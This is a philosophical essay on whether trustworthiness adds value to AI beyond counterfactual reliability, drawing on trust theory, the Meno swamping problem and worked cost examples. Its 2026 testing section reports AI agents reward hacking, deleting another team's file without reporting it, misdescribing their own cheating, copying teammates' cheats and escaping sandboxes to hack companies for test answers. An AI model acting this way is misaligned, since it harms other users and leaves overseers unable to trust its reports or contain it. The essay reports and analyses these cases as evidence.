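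Even if this argument succeeded, it would be of little use to someone who wants trustworthy AI, because the achievement belongs to the person who trusts. A child-welfare screener who relies on a program's score only as much as it warrants also succeeds through competence. If such successes are valuable for their own sake, so is hers, and it would be just as valuable if the program were merely reliable.

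### The step from trust to trustworthiness

These arguments are about trust, and it takes a further argument to show that trustworthiness, the property of deserving trust, is also valuable. Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness* compares the way trust fits trustworthy people with the way fear fits dangerous things. The comparison shows why the further argument is needed, since fear of dangerous things is good to have even though danger isn't good.

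McLeod suggests, speculatively, that if trust is intrinsically worthwhile because it is a sign of respect, this presumably holds only when the trust is justified, since otherwise the respect is misplaced. But this connects the value of trust more with the truster's reasons than with the other party's character. Zholia Alemi's patients, for example, had good reason to trust a woman who worked openly as a psychiatrist, so their trust may have been justified although she was a fraud. Even if trust had value only when the other party was trustworthy, trustworthiness might be only a condition of trust's value. Similarly, people may need a quiet room to enjoy a string quartet, but the quiet need not be valuable for its own sake.

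Friendship supports this view better. Suppose a man's oldest friend has secretly despised him for years and laughs about his confidences with people he will never meet. The man never finds out, and it never affects what anyone does for him. His trust has comforted him as much as it would have if his friend had deserved it. Most people would still say that he has missed something important. He wanted a friend who deserved his trust, and he didn't have one. In this case, trustworthiness seems to be part of the good of friendship itself.

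This is the most promising argument for the view, but it applies only to certain relationships. If the man learned that the driver who takes him into town every day does it only for the wages, he would have no reason to think his journeys had been worth less than he thought.

### Whether trustworthiness is a virtue

Trustworthiness might also be worth having for its own sake because it is a virtue, like honesty or courage. This argument does not depend on the value of trust, since many people think an admirable character is good in itself. Wright (2010), in *Trust and trustworthiness*, objects to equating trustworthiness with reliability partly because it takes the virtue out of being trustworthy.

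Nancy Nyquist Potter has developed this idea in the most detail. She distinguishes specific trustworthiness, which a person has towards particular people, from full trustworthiness, which is part of a person's character. A convicted criminal may be devoted to his mother, and she may be right to trust him, but we wouldn't call him a trustworthy man. A fully trustworthy person is disposed to respond appropriately to trust, given their relationship to the person who trusts them and other virtues such as justice and compassion.

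Jones argues that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Her objection is that trustworthiness can itself require someone to let another person down. Honesty differs in this respect, because although justice may require someone to lie, it makes no sense to say that honesty requires it. She doesn't rely on the familiar complaint that trustworthiness can serve bad ends, since courage can too. Nor does she rely on the fact that good people sometimes have to betray someone's trust, since honest people sometimes have to lie.

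Jones gives the example of a spy who has infiltrated the command of a genocidal army. Both the army and the liberation movement that sent him to stop it are counting on him, so he can be trustworthy towards the movement only by being untrustworthy towards the army. She says the conflict lies within trustworthiness itself, because "they are counting on me" is the reason on both sides. If trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nobody can be required to show a vice.

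McLeod says that Potter could reply either that the spy disappoints the army's trust without being untrustworthy, or that he is untrustworthy only in the specific sense. Both replies seem reasonable, since it is surely appropriate to betray the trust of a genocidal army. *Trustworthiness as a virtue*, a thesis that defends the same general position, treats the ability to use discretion as central and compares it with *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

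In Practical Ethics' *Trust and Institutions*, the philosopher Roger Crisp also follows Aristotle, who thought that a virtue lies between a vice of deficiency and a vice of excess. Crisp thinks a trustworthy person is reliable when she should be and for the right reasons, so it must be possible to be too reliable. His example is the Great Train Robbers, who all turned up as agreed to hold up a train in 1963. Crisp gives Ronnie Biggs, one of the robbers, no moral credit for being there. One reader found it odd to suggest that Biggs would have been more virtuous if he had failed to appear. Crisp conceded that this view of virtue was counter-intuitive, but maintained that Biggs would have been better in one respect.

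These replies can probably save the claim that trustworthiness is a virtue, but they leave trustworthiness with little value of its own. We admire the spy because he can tell a just cause from a genocidal one and acts on the difference. Biggs's accomplices could count on him completely, and we don't admire him for it. Justice and good judgement seem to explain both reactions. Jones herself thinks that people care about trustworthiness partly because it "resists moralization". People who aren't fully virtuous, and whose plans aren't either, still need others they can count on. This explains well why trustworthiness is useful, but it does not suggest that trustworthiness is valuable for its own sake.

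### Putting a program in place of the person

The arguments about respect do not seem to apply to present AI. Suppose a hospital runs a scan through one program, gets a clear answer, and immediately runs it through a second. Unlike in the railway station example, this insults no one and is a sensible precaution. Developers can also restrict what a program may do, or feed it misleading data in a test, without denying it any respect it is owed. This assumes that the program is not a moral agent. If it were one, using it at all would raise more serious moral concerns than checking its answers.

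Cohen's account gives a similar result. A woman asks a chat assistant to remind her to take a pill each morning, and it says it will. The reply has the form of an accepted invitation, but on Cohen's account there is a trust relationship only if the assistant has taken on an obligation to her and is the kind of thing that commitments can motivate. The functional "ought" that Simion and Kelp ascribe to programs is not enough. She may still have a commitment from the company to rely on. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) likewise holds that trust in AI is possible only if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity.

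Friendship requires still more, because friends trust and care about each other. An assistant can tell a user "I trust you", but trusting someone means being vulnerable to her, and a program that can't be hurt has nothing to lose if she lets it down. If it has no feelings, it can't care about her pleasures and sorrows either. Talking to it may still comfort her, and that comfort has value. But the man whose friend despised him was comforted too, and most people think he was missing something.

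Crisp thinks that institutions can have virtues. When a reader objected that virtues require feelings, he replied that a capacity to act in certain ways might be enough for some of them, such as justice. If so, a program might have those virtues too. But a virtue without feelings or motives is close to trustworthiness as Simion and Kelp define it, and its value would again seem to lie in its results.

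### What patients could lose

AI could displace trust that is valuable for its own sake, even if trust in AI is not. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) imagines Brendan, a man with a painful chronic illness whose GP, Dr Smith, has supported him for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can help.

Hatherley thinks trust matters in medicine partly for its effects. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment. But he also thinks trust gives the relationship between doctor and patient its special importance. The patient arrives sick and vulnerable, and the doctor is obliged to use her power for the patient's benefit.

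Hatherley sees little threat to patients' trust in doctors if AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, because patients would still be trusting the doctor's judgement. But if programs become better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on the program's judgement for the most important decisions. Like Ryan, he holds that nobody can, strictly speaking, trust a program, so Brendan would be relying on a program for decisions he used to trust a doctor to make.

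This conclusion is plausible as a warning, but Hatherley offers no evidence that patients' trust has declined. Brendan trusts Dr Smith not only to be right but also to listen, tell him the truth and keep his interests in mind when a treatment has unpleasant side effects. She could still do all this while deferring to a program about the cause of his pain, much as doctors already accept laboratory results. Some advocates of medical AI even expect it to improve communication between doctors and patients. The danger is greater if a health service decides that Brendan no longer needs to see Dr Smith because the program makes the diagnosis.

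Many patients would also accept some loss of trust in return for a better diagnosis. Still, Hatherley has identified a possible harm that greater reliability would not remove and could even increase, because the more reliable a program is, the more doctors should defer to it. Making the program trustworthy in Simion and Kelp's sense would not help either, but keeping someone like Dr Smith involved would.

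John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who study how technology changes moral beliefs, expect similar effects outside medicine. Visitors to a strange city once had to ask passers-by for directions, but now they look at their phones. This removes an occasion for trust between strangers, though it insults no one. Danaher and Sætra suggest that as machines outperform people at more tasks, people may begin to distrust human abilities even where no machine is available. People who believe that software can detect lies may also see less need to take anyone's word. If people come to think of themselves as a kind of machine, a habit Sætra calls "robotomorphy", they may judge one another only by their reliability.

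The effect could also go the other way. Choosing to trust a person when a machine could do the job may show him more respect than it did when there was no alternative, so trust between people might seem more valuable as it becomes rarer. Danaher and Sætra admit that much of this is speculative. They are also discussing what people will believe is valuable, which can differ from what is valuable. People who stopped caring whether their friends deserved their trust might be mistaken.

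### A system that cared

The arguments against final value in present AI depend on what present AI lacks, so they might not apply to a future system. That system would have to care about people for their own sake. One that looked after its user only because this helped it towards some other goal would be like Simpson's egoist. Concern that came from training could still count if the system treated its user's welfare as important in itself, since human concern has causes too, including upbringing.

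The system would also have to understand that she was counting on it and treat this as a reason to act, as Jones requires. It would probably need to be able to refuse, because accepting one of Cohen's invitations means little if one can't decline it. Friendship would require the system to have something of its own at stake, so that it could trust her in return and she could let it down.

It would be hard to know whether any system met these conditions, and Danaher and Sætra disagree about what would count as evidence. Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that a robot that consistently acts as though it were benevolent probably is benevolent. Sætra regards such behaviour as an imitation produced by programming. The egoist gives some reason to doubt Danaher's view, because she can behave like a devoted friend for as long as it benefits her. Danaher could reply that she would reveal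 her motives when it stopped benefiting her. But it might never stop, and then her behaviour would look the same as a real friend's.

If a system did meet the conditions, trusting it would express respect for something that could deserve respect. A friendship with it could be good for its own sake, partly because the system was trustworthy. This would matter much more for a companion or a personal assistant than for a scan reader that patients never meet. If two equally skilled radiologists never met their patients but only one cared about them, many people would think better of her. But they would be admiring her kindness, and it is not clear that being trustworthy would add anything to the kindness of either a radiologist or a scan reader.

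Such a system would also change what people owed it. If Simpson is right about threats and deceit, developers who used them to control a system that really cared about people would have a reason to stop. They would have to weigh that reason against the risk of being wrong about the system.

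## Whether anything of value is left once reliability is held fixed

A system that cared about people is still hypothetical, but hospitals already buy programs that read scans. A buyer wants to know whether trustworthiness would add anything to a program that already works as well as it should. A defender of reliability has a short argument that it would not, the absorption argument:

1. Trustworthiness is valuable only because it makes a system behave reliably.
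2. If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
3. So trustworthiness adds no value to a system that is already reliable.

"Reliable" here has to mean counterfactually reliable, the consistent competence that Dorsch and Deroy have in mind. The defender can accept that trustworthiness is useful as a means to reliability. Shopkeepers look for honest cashiers because honesty keeps the till accurate, and developers may find that the easiest way to get a reliable system is to build a trustworthy one. The defender claims only that honesty would add nothing of value if the till were certain to be accurate anyway.

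People who hold the institutional account will reject the word "only", since they think trustworthiness also gives a prisoner someone who owes him reasons. The absorption argument assumes they are wrong, so it can't be used to show that they are. The premise about means and ends is more general, and philosophers have argued for decades over a version of it about knowledge.

### The road to Larissa

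In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is worth more than true belief, since a traveller who correctly believes that a road leads to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows it does. Plato answers that knowledge is "tied down" to the truth. If the road seems at first to go the wrong way, a traveller with only a true belief may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows keeps going.

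The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes how this became a problem for reliabilism, which defines knowledge roughly as true belief that comes from a reliable process. Linda Zagzebski compares belief to coffee: a good cup from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. If true beliefs are like good coffee, a reliable process doesn't make them any better, and reliabilists can't explain why knowledge is worth more than true belief alone. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of the truth swamps the value of the process. It rests on the "Swamping Thesis", which is the absorption argument's premise about means and ends.

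A patient with a correct diagnosis is in the same position as someone with a good cup of coffee. But the hospital still has thousands of scans to read, so it has strong reason to choose a reliable machine. The absorption argument applies Zagzebski's reasoning to the coffee machine instead of the cup. If two machines would make equally good coffee in all circumstances, a café owner has no obvious reason to care what makes them reliable.

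J. Adam Carter doubts the Swamping Thesis, which holds that a means adds no value once the good it aims at is present. He and Benjamin Jarvis argue that anyone who accepts it should also accept that a means adds no value once that good has failed to appear. Good grounds for a belief would then be worthless whether the belief was true or false, which is hard to accept. By the same reasoning, trustworthiness would add nothing to reliable or unreliable systems, so nobody would ever have a reason to want it, even as a means. Other philosophers have criticised this argument, but it does show that the value of a means depends on when we assess it. A buyer seldom knows whether a program is reliable in the sense she cares about. Until she finds out, anything that makes reliability more likely is valuable to her.

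Zagzebski herself thinks that knowledge includes the way a person came to believe something, much as people judge an act partly by its motive. Coffee, by contrast, is separate from the machine that made it. Her view would support valuing trustworthiness in a friend, because help given gladly differs from help given grudgingly. It gives less support for valuing trustworthiness in a program that reads medical scans, because the patient receives a report, which is as separate from the program as coffee is from the machine.

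### What users gain from good reasons

*Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel 2011) applies the Meno problem to technology and contrasts two views of what designers owe users. On the "trustworthiness ethic", designers should make a product as reliable and safe as possible, then persuade people of this by whatever means work. On the "justified trust ethic", users should also have adequate reasons to rely on the product and to feel entitled to its good performance. One could object that people are better off relying on trustworthy technology whether or not they can justify doing so, just as the traveller gets to Larissa without knowing the way.

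Nickel states this objection in order to reject it, which readers of later work can easily miss. *Questioning the Role of Moral AI as an Adviser* (Serafimova, 2021), for example, repeats the objection without his replies. The objection is also narrower than the absorption argument. Nickel uses "trustworthy" here to mean little more than reliable and safe, and he asks what a user gains from having good reasons to believe that a product is trustworthy.

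Nickel's main reply follows Plato. Suppose someone joins a social networking site because his friends have had no trouble with it. One of them then exposes her private details by mistake and tells him the site's software was to blame. If his friends' experience was his only reason for trusting the site, he may stop trusting it. If he also knew that an independent body had checked the site's privacy, he might hesitate to leave. Nickel adds that the same could happen with a radiation treatment for cancer, where giving up a sound technology would do far more harm. He also argues that giving people reasons respects their ability to decide for themselves.

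The site protects his details equally well in both versions of the story, so the benefit identified in the reply about stability does not come from greater reliability. It comes from whether he keeps relying on something that deserves it. Nickel suggests two kinds of evidence that people can use without calculating probabilities. They can learn that someone will be penalized if the technology fails, or that independent parties who share their values have staked their reputations on it. Both are facts about people and institutions, so his argument supports the institutional account more than it supports any claim about software.

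### The cost of guards

Simpson gives a different reason to think trust adds something. He argues that reliance based on trust is often more stable than reliance secured by force or deceit, and takes less work to maintain. Threats fail when the other person finds a way to resist or escape, and lies fail when she sees through them. Someone who has accepted your trust has a reason to act that will last through many changes of circumstance. Threats also require people to watch for disobedience and punish it. Simpson borrows the term "guard labour" for this work, which produces nothing itself. A deceiver has to keep control of what the other person finds out, whereas someone who trusts her can ask and let her decide.

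Companies that use AI agents spend a good deal on guard labour. They restrict what the agents can access, log their actions, and use people or other programs to look for misbehaviour. An agent that would follow its instructions without being watched could save much of this expense.

A defender of reliability can absorb both of Simpson's benefits. Stability under changing circumstances is counterfactual reliability, and any agent that would behave well without guards saves on guarding, whether or not it has accepted anyone's trust. Simpson himself says that trust is sometimes the less stable and less efficient option. His argument does give developers a reason to aim for trustworthiness if they can produce it, because a system that treated people's reliance as a reason to act might need less watching than one that behaved well only under supervision. Trustworthiness would then be a good way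 to achieve reliability, which is consistent with the absorption argument.

### Two systems with the same test score

An invented example shows how much counterfactual reliability can explain. An insurer is choosing between two systems for deciding claims. Each errs in 1% of tested cases, but users describe system A as trustworthy and system B as untrustworthy. Of the next 10,000 real claims, 500 are unlike anything in the tests. A still errs in 1% of these, while B errs in 40%.

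Each system makes 95 errors on the 9,500 ordinary claims. On the unusual ones, A makes 5 more and B makes 200 more, for totals of 100 and 295. If an error costs 20 units, A's errors cost 2,000 and B's cost 5,900. The insurer could pay staff to check B's decisions, at 1 unit per check. Suppose a check always catches an error.

| Option | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total cost |
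|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no checks | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| B, no checks | 295 | 5,900 | 0 | 5,900 |
| B, 500 unusual claims checked | 95 | 1,900 | 500 | 2,400 |
| B, all claims checked | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Checking a claim is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5%. For B's unusual claims the chance is 40%, so each check costs 1 unit and saves 8 on average. For a claim picked at random from all of B's claims, the chance is only 2.95%, so a check saves 0.59 units on average, less than its cost. The insurer therefore gains from checking only if it can tell which claims are unusual. If B flagged those claims itself, as a conscientious clerk would, the insurer would save 3,500 units.

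Without checks, the gap between the two systems is 3,900 units, all of it from B's 195 extra errors on unfamiliar claims. Across the whole workload, A is right 99% of the time and B 97.05% of the time. That difference in reliability is enough to explain why the insurer should prefer A, without appealing to goodwill or obligations, so the 3,900 units don't measure any value that trustworthiness has beyond reliability. Systems can also be more or less reliable at flagging difficult claims.

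Now suppose B's developers improve it until it errs on only 1% of unusual claims. The two systems are equally reliable, and each costs 2,000 units to run without checks. But A's developer may have published independent tests on unusual claims, while B's has published nothing, and the insurer may remember how badly B used to do. The insurer would then keep checking B's 500 unusual claims, spending 500 units to catch five errors that would have cost 100 in total. It would lose 400 units because it did not know that B had improved.

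This example puts numbers on Nickel's point about justification, that good evidence of reliability still has value when reliability is equal. Purves and colleagues could count the 400 units as a benefit of trustworthiness, because on their account a trustworthy institution publishes such evidence. Dorsch and Deroy could reply that the insurer only lacked information about reliability, and that the difference disappears once it has that information. Both descriptions are accurate, but insurers and hospitals rarely have all the information they need, so the benefit matters in practice under either description.

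### Test results and conduct in 2026

System B's sudden decline is invented, but tests of AI models in 2026 show similar gaps between how well a model scores and how it behaves. Many of these tests concern reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a good score without doing the task properly. The security startup Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but a check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

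OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Gray Swan recorded rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within a week of each other. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

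AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating cheated. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits, and any step outside those limits to reach the goal counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The rate did not rise or fall steadily across OpenAI's newer models. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*), so a buyer can't infer good conduct from high scores.

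She also can't rely on the model's own account. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some may have misunderstood the rules. Training a model to sound better might make matters worse. If its developers penalised it whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, it might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would think it was improving.

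The closest match to system B is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. The effect persisted when agents were given a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Someone who tested such agents one at a time would greatly overestimate how well they would behave in a team.

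Some failures have happened outside tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In one case in July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents performed extremely well at hacking.

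These findings are strong evidence that we need more than performance from AI, but they are not evidence that we need more than reliability, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment is unreliable at staying inside it. Gray Swan, AISI and Vaid all report conduct as a failure rate, which is how a defender of reliability would want to measure it.

### One property or several

Gray Swan scores cheating separately from other conduct, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model could do well on one such test and badly on another. For example, it might almost never cheat but often bluff by guessing when it does not know a fact. Whether a buyer thought it trustworthy would then depend on which habit she had tested.

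The obligation account can easily accommodate such a model, because Simion and Kelp start with trustworthiness to do a particular thing. A model can therefore be trustworthy about keeping to the rules of a task and untrustworthy about admitting ignorance. This would be harder to explain if trustworthiness were a character trait. A person who cared about her colleagues would avoid both cheating and bluffing, and people often treat one kind of dishonesty as a warning of others. The same reasoning about AI appears in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

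Some evidence supports that reasoning. Vaid's agents carried cheating over to new problems, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. So different kinds of cheating may well have a common source. Gray Swan's results hint at a wider pattern. Of three recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and was also the hardest to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Sol came second on all three measures and Gemini 4 Neon came last. But three models, two of them from the same developer, are too few to confirm it, and none of these tests measures bluffing about facts.

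If trustworthiness is several separate dispositions, a buyer learns little from the word and should ask for the failure rate of each one instead. A defender of reliability could then count each disposition as a kind of reliability. If trustworthiness is a single property, good conduct in one area would help predict conduct in untested areas. That would be useful to an insurer facing 500 unfamiliar claims, but only as evidence of reliability, so it would add nothing once the insurer knew how reliable the AI was.

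### Accuracy, safety and belief

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that a high success rate is not enough to make a source of information trustworthy. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), he accepts that generative AI is usually accurate but says it fails two conditions, one for trusting people and one for trusting objects.

A trustworthy human informant has to believe what she tells you. Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution at school, and teaches it well, because it is her job. He says her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but a pupil who later learned the truth would feel betrayed. He thinks generative AI cannot believe what it tells us because it imitates human reasoning without understanding its own output, though he notes some researchers disagree.

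The teacher is accurate but fails the belief condition, so accuracy alone can't meet it. It is less clear what her pupils lose. If she would have taught the same lessons and answered every question equally well in all circumstances, they have learned as much biology as other teachers' pupils. They may still have wanted a sincere teacher, but most people don't want sincerity from an encyclopedia, and it is not obvious that they should want it from a program that answers factual questions.

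Pritchard's condition for trustworthiness in objects is safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have failed to happen. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but almost fails on every jump because of a design flaw. He calls it reliable, because its success rate is high, but not trustworthy, because it could so easily fail. He says this is why parachutists carry a reserve.

The reserve parachute does not support his distinction as well as he thinks. If two parachutes each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The reserve makes a jump a hundred times less likely to end in disaster, which is reason enough to carry one. To separate safety from reliability, we would need to compare two parachutes that each had a 1% chance of failing across all relevant circumstances, but one of which came close to failing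 on every jump. A jumper who was certain of those figures would have little reason to pay more for the one that didn't. In real life she should avoid the one that nearly fails, because a small change in the weather or the packing might push its failure rate far above 1%.

Pritchard's lottery example is better. Someone who reflects on the odds can be almost certain that her ticket has lost, but Pritchard says she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a respected newspaper. This is plausible even if misprints are more common than winning tickets. So knowledge may well require more than a high probability of being right. He adds that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds alone. A simpler explanation for that reaction is that checking the result takes a minute and the ticket could be worth millions.

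Pritchard defines reliability as a success rate. He mentions in a note that some philosophers use the word more broadly, in a way that might include safety, but he is sceptical of this. Counterfactual reliability, however, includes how something performs under small changes in circumstances that could easily have occurred, so a parachute or program that fails under such changes does badly by that standard. Defenders of reliability therefore already want most of what Pritchard wants from safety, though accuracy on a test is not enough to show that a system has it.

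Pritchard thinks generative AI is an unsafe source because it is indifferent to the truth. He points out that it often invents facts and then withdraws them as soon as a user objects. He allows that future AI might be a safe source, and he says that people can gain knowledge from today's systems if they check the answers instead of trusting them.

### Reasons that a user would accept

The reasons behind a system's decisions are a more promising candidate for what matters beyond reliability. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* proposes two conditions for warranted trust in automation. First, the user must have good grounds to expect the system to do its job adequately, such as her own experience with it or the judgement of people as well placed as she is. Second, if she knew what had influenced the system and thought it over, she would accept those influences as relevant and give them similar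 weight.

Nickel gives the example of software that selects job applicants for a recruiter who cares about fairness and diversity. The software ignores sex, age and name, but the recruiter might believe that fairness requires her to consider such facts to help groups that employers have treated badly. Relying on the software could then go against her values, even though the software worked as its designers intended.

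A defender of reliability will say that this software is unreliable at producing the shortlists she wants. We can rule that out by comparing two programs that would produce the same shortlists in all relevant circumstances. One judges applicants by their experience, and the other by which word processor they used, which coincidentally selects the same people. The recruiter gets equally good candidates from both, so the absorption argument works as far as her interest in good candidates goes.

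A rejected applicant may see it differently. If she asks why she was turned down, a company using the program based on experience can give her a true reason that bears on her fitness for the job. The other company can only admit that it rejected her because of her word processor, or invent a better reason. Both companies would have turned her down, but only the first considered her application on its merits. Nobody has a similar complaint against a weather forecast that predicts rain accurately by an odd method, because forecasting the weather doesn't involve judging a person who is owed fair consideration.

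## Whether aiming at trustworthiness helps or harms the people who rely on AI

According to the absorption argument, making a reliable program trustworthy would not improve it. The philosopher Nicholas George Carroll thinks doing so could make the program worse. In *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability* (*Philosophy & Technology*), he argues that developers should build merely reliable AI, because AI with goodwill would expose people to a kind of harm that other machines can't cause.

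### A machine that could betray

An AI consultancy summarises the article in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Carroll starts from Baier's goodwill account and considers three things that goodwill could mean in a machine. The machine might be capable of ill will but act reliably for other reasons. It might have friendly feelings towards us. Or it might treat our counting on it as a compelling reason to act, as Jones requires. Carroll thinks present AI has none of these dispositions but that future AI could. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

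1. Anyone who trusts a party accepts a risk of betrayal, which is a deeper harm than a malfunction.
2. A trustworthy AI would act from a disposition such as goodwill, and even a strong disposition sometimes fails to show itself.
3. That failure would be a betrayal, whereas a merely reliable AI can only malfunction.
4. Developers can choose which kind of AI to build.
5. So they should build the merely reliable kind.

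Carroll gives the example of an artificial nanny. If it looked after children because it was fond of them, it might suddenly come to hate people and betray the parents who had trusted it. A merely reliable nanny might break down, but that wouldn't be a betrayal, just as it isn't one when a bookshelf collapses.

Not every failure by a trustworthy party is a betrayal, since a human nanny who faints has betrayed nobody. Goodwill would therefore add one risk to those that any machine carries, and the parents might accept it if goodwill made failures rarer. Suppose a malfunction does harm H, and a betrayal does the same harm plus a further hurt B. The reliable nanny fails with probability p and the trustworthy one with probability q. Even if all the trustworthy nanny's failures were betrayals, the family would be better off with it whenever

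q(H + B) < pH

If betrayal doubles the harm, the trustworthy nanny has to fail less than half as often. It could, because a nanny that cared about the children might notice dangers that nobody had programmed it to look for. But a nanny that turned against a child could use all its skills to hurt her, while a broken one might simply stop, so H itself could be much larger for the trustworthy nanny. This seems to me the most worrying part of Carroll's example, but a defender of reliability would also want to know how bad a failure would be.

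The argument also applies to only some accounts of trustworthiness. On Simion and Kelp's account, a program can be strongly disposed to do its job without being capable of ill will. On the institutional account, people depend on the company as well as the machine. A company that sold recordings of the children would betray their parents even if its AI nanny had no mind.

Carroll's case is strongest for something like an AI that reads medical scans, since patients have little to gain from its affection. It is weaker for an AI companion. People accept the risk that their friends will betray them because friendship is impossible without it, and if a machine could be a friend, the same risk might be worth taking. For now, the more pressing problem is that people may treat a machine as a friend when it is only reliable.

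### Compassion that is not evidence

In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Joseph Masotti calls this difficulty the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap". He asks us to imagine a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a warm smile and a worried voice, and another makes the same offer in a monotone. Most people would trust the first stranger more. Masotti thinks this is usually reasonable, because people who express compassion generally do care and so are more likely to help.

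The habit misleads people when they talk to software. In Masotti's main example, Alan is struggling with his mental health and confides in a chatbot called FriendGPT. It replies that his troubles hurt it and that it will be there when he needs it, while its avatar smiles. Alan comes to trust it to keep supporting him. But its owner could change it or shut it down at any time, and he can't tell that from the smile. Masotti mentions that users of Replika, a real companion app, were greatly distressed when its owner removed some of its features.

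Expressions of guilt can mislead in the same way. When a friend apologises for gossiping and looks as though she feels terrible, that is some sign she won't do it again. When a digital companion apologises with a pained expression, its user may likewise forgive it and expect it to change, but the expression isn't evidence that the companion feels guilty or will behave differently.

A display such as a smile is evidence of trustworthiness to the extent that trustworthy parties give it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of helpful strangers smile and 20% of unhelpful ones do. If a stranger was equally likely to be either, a smile raises the chance that he is helpful from 50% to 80%. But if 95% of good companion apps and 95% of bad ones speak warmly, a warm reply doesn't change the chance that the app is good.

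Masotti's claim is therefore partly an empirical claim about the apps on sale. Developers train a model's manner and conduct together, so warmth might go with good conduct in some products. But any company can give its product a warm voice, and this costs much less than guaranteeing years of support, so users have no good reason to treat the voice as a sign of the guarantee.

Masotti argues that most current AI is untrustworthy on accounts of trustworthiness that require good motives, a response to being trusted, or shared values. He does not discuss Simion and Kelp's account, on which a well-functioning program could be trustworthy. This omission barely weakens his argument, because FriendGPT's smile would be no better as evidence that it fulfils its function.

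The gap is also a problem for people who want only reliability. FriendGPT might support Alan for years, but he would still have a bad reason for expecting it to, and the same reason would lead him to rely on a worse app. Following Carroll's advice would not protect him if developers built a merely reliable machine and gave it the manner of a devoted friend.

### How far a warm manner wins trust

People respond socially to machines, even against their own beliefs. Masotti cites research in which people gave computers overly polite feedback on their performance while denying that computers have feelings. In another study, by Sherry Turkle and her colleagues, a developer of a robot called Cog spent about half an hour showing thirty children how it worked. The children saw that it ran on a long list of instructions, but within minutes they were competing for its attention again.

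Because of these findings, Masotti doubts that regular reminders, such as a notice telling Alan that FriendGPT has no feelings, would do much good. His doubt is reasonable, but being polite to a computer is different from trusting it with a secret, and he accepts that one can't generalise from children to adults. A reminder might still prevent some misplaced trust.

More direct evidence is mixed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reviews research suggesting that people tend to trust AI more when it seems more human and autonomous, but most of the studies took place in controlled settings. People also trust AI more readily with technical tasks such as data analysis than with tasks that call for emotional intelligence. If that holds outside the laboratory, an AI with a warm manner has to overcome some initial reluctance before anyone trusts it as Alan does.

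PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised experiment on conversation with a chatbot. Some participants read about a life-and-death moral dilemma, and the rest read about a less serious one. The chatbot then gave a reply, written in advance by the researchers, that either accepted harm to some people for a better overall result or refused on principle to cause harm. Participants rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. The researchers were surprised that conversational style did not by itself guarantee trust.

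This result counts against the idea that a friendly tone is enough to win people over. But the experiment measured what people said about a chatbot after a brief exchange, and Alan's trust might take months to develop. It also didn't measure whether anyone would act on the chatbot's advice.

### If people will trust these systems anyway

The best reply to Carroll is that his safer option may not exist. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, expects people to trust personal AI assistants because they will interact with them so intimately. If he is right, withholding goodwill from an assistant would not stop its users from trusting it, and they would be safer if it deserved their trust.

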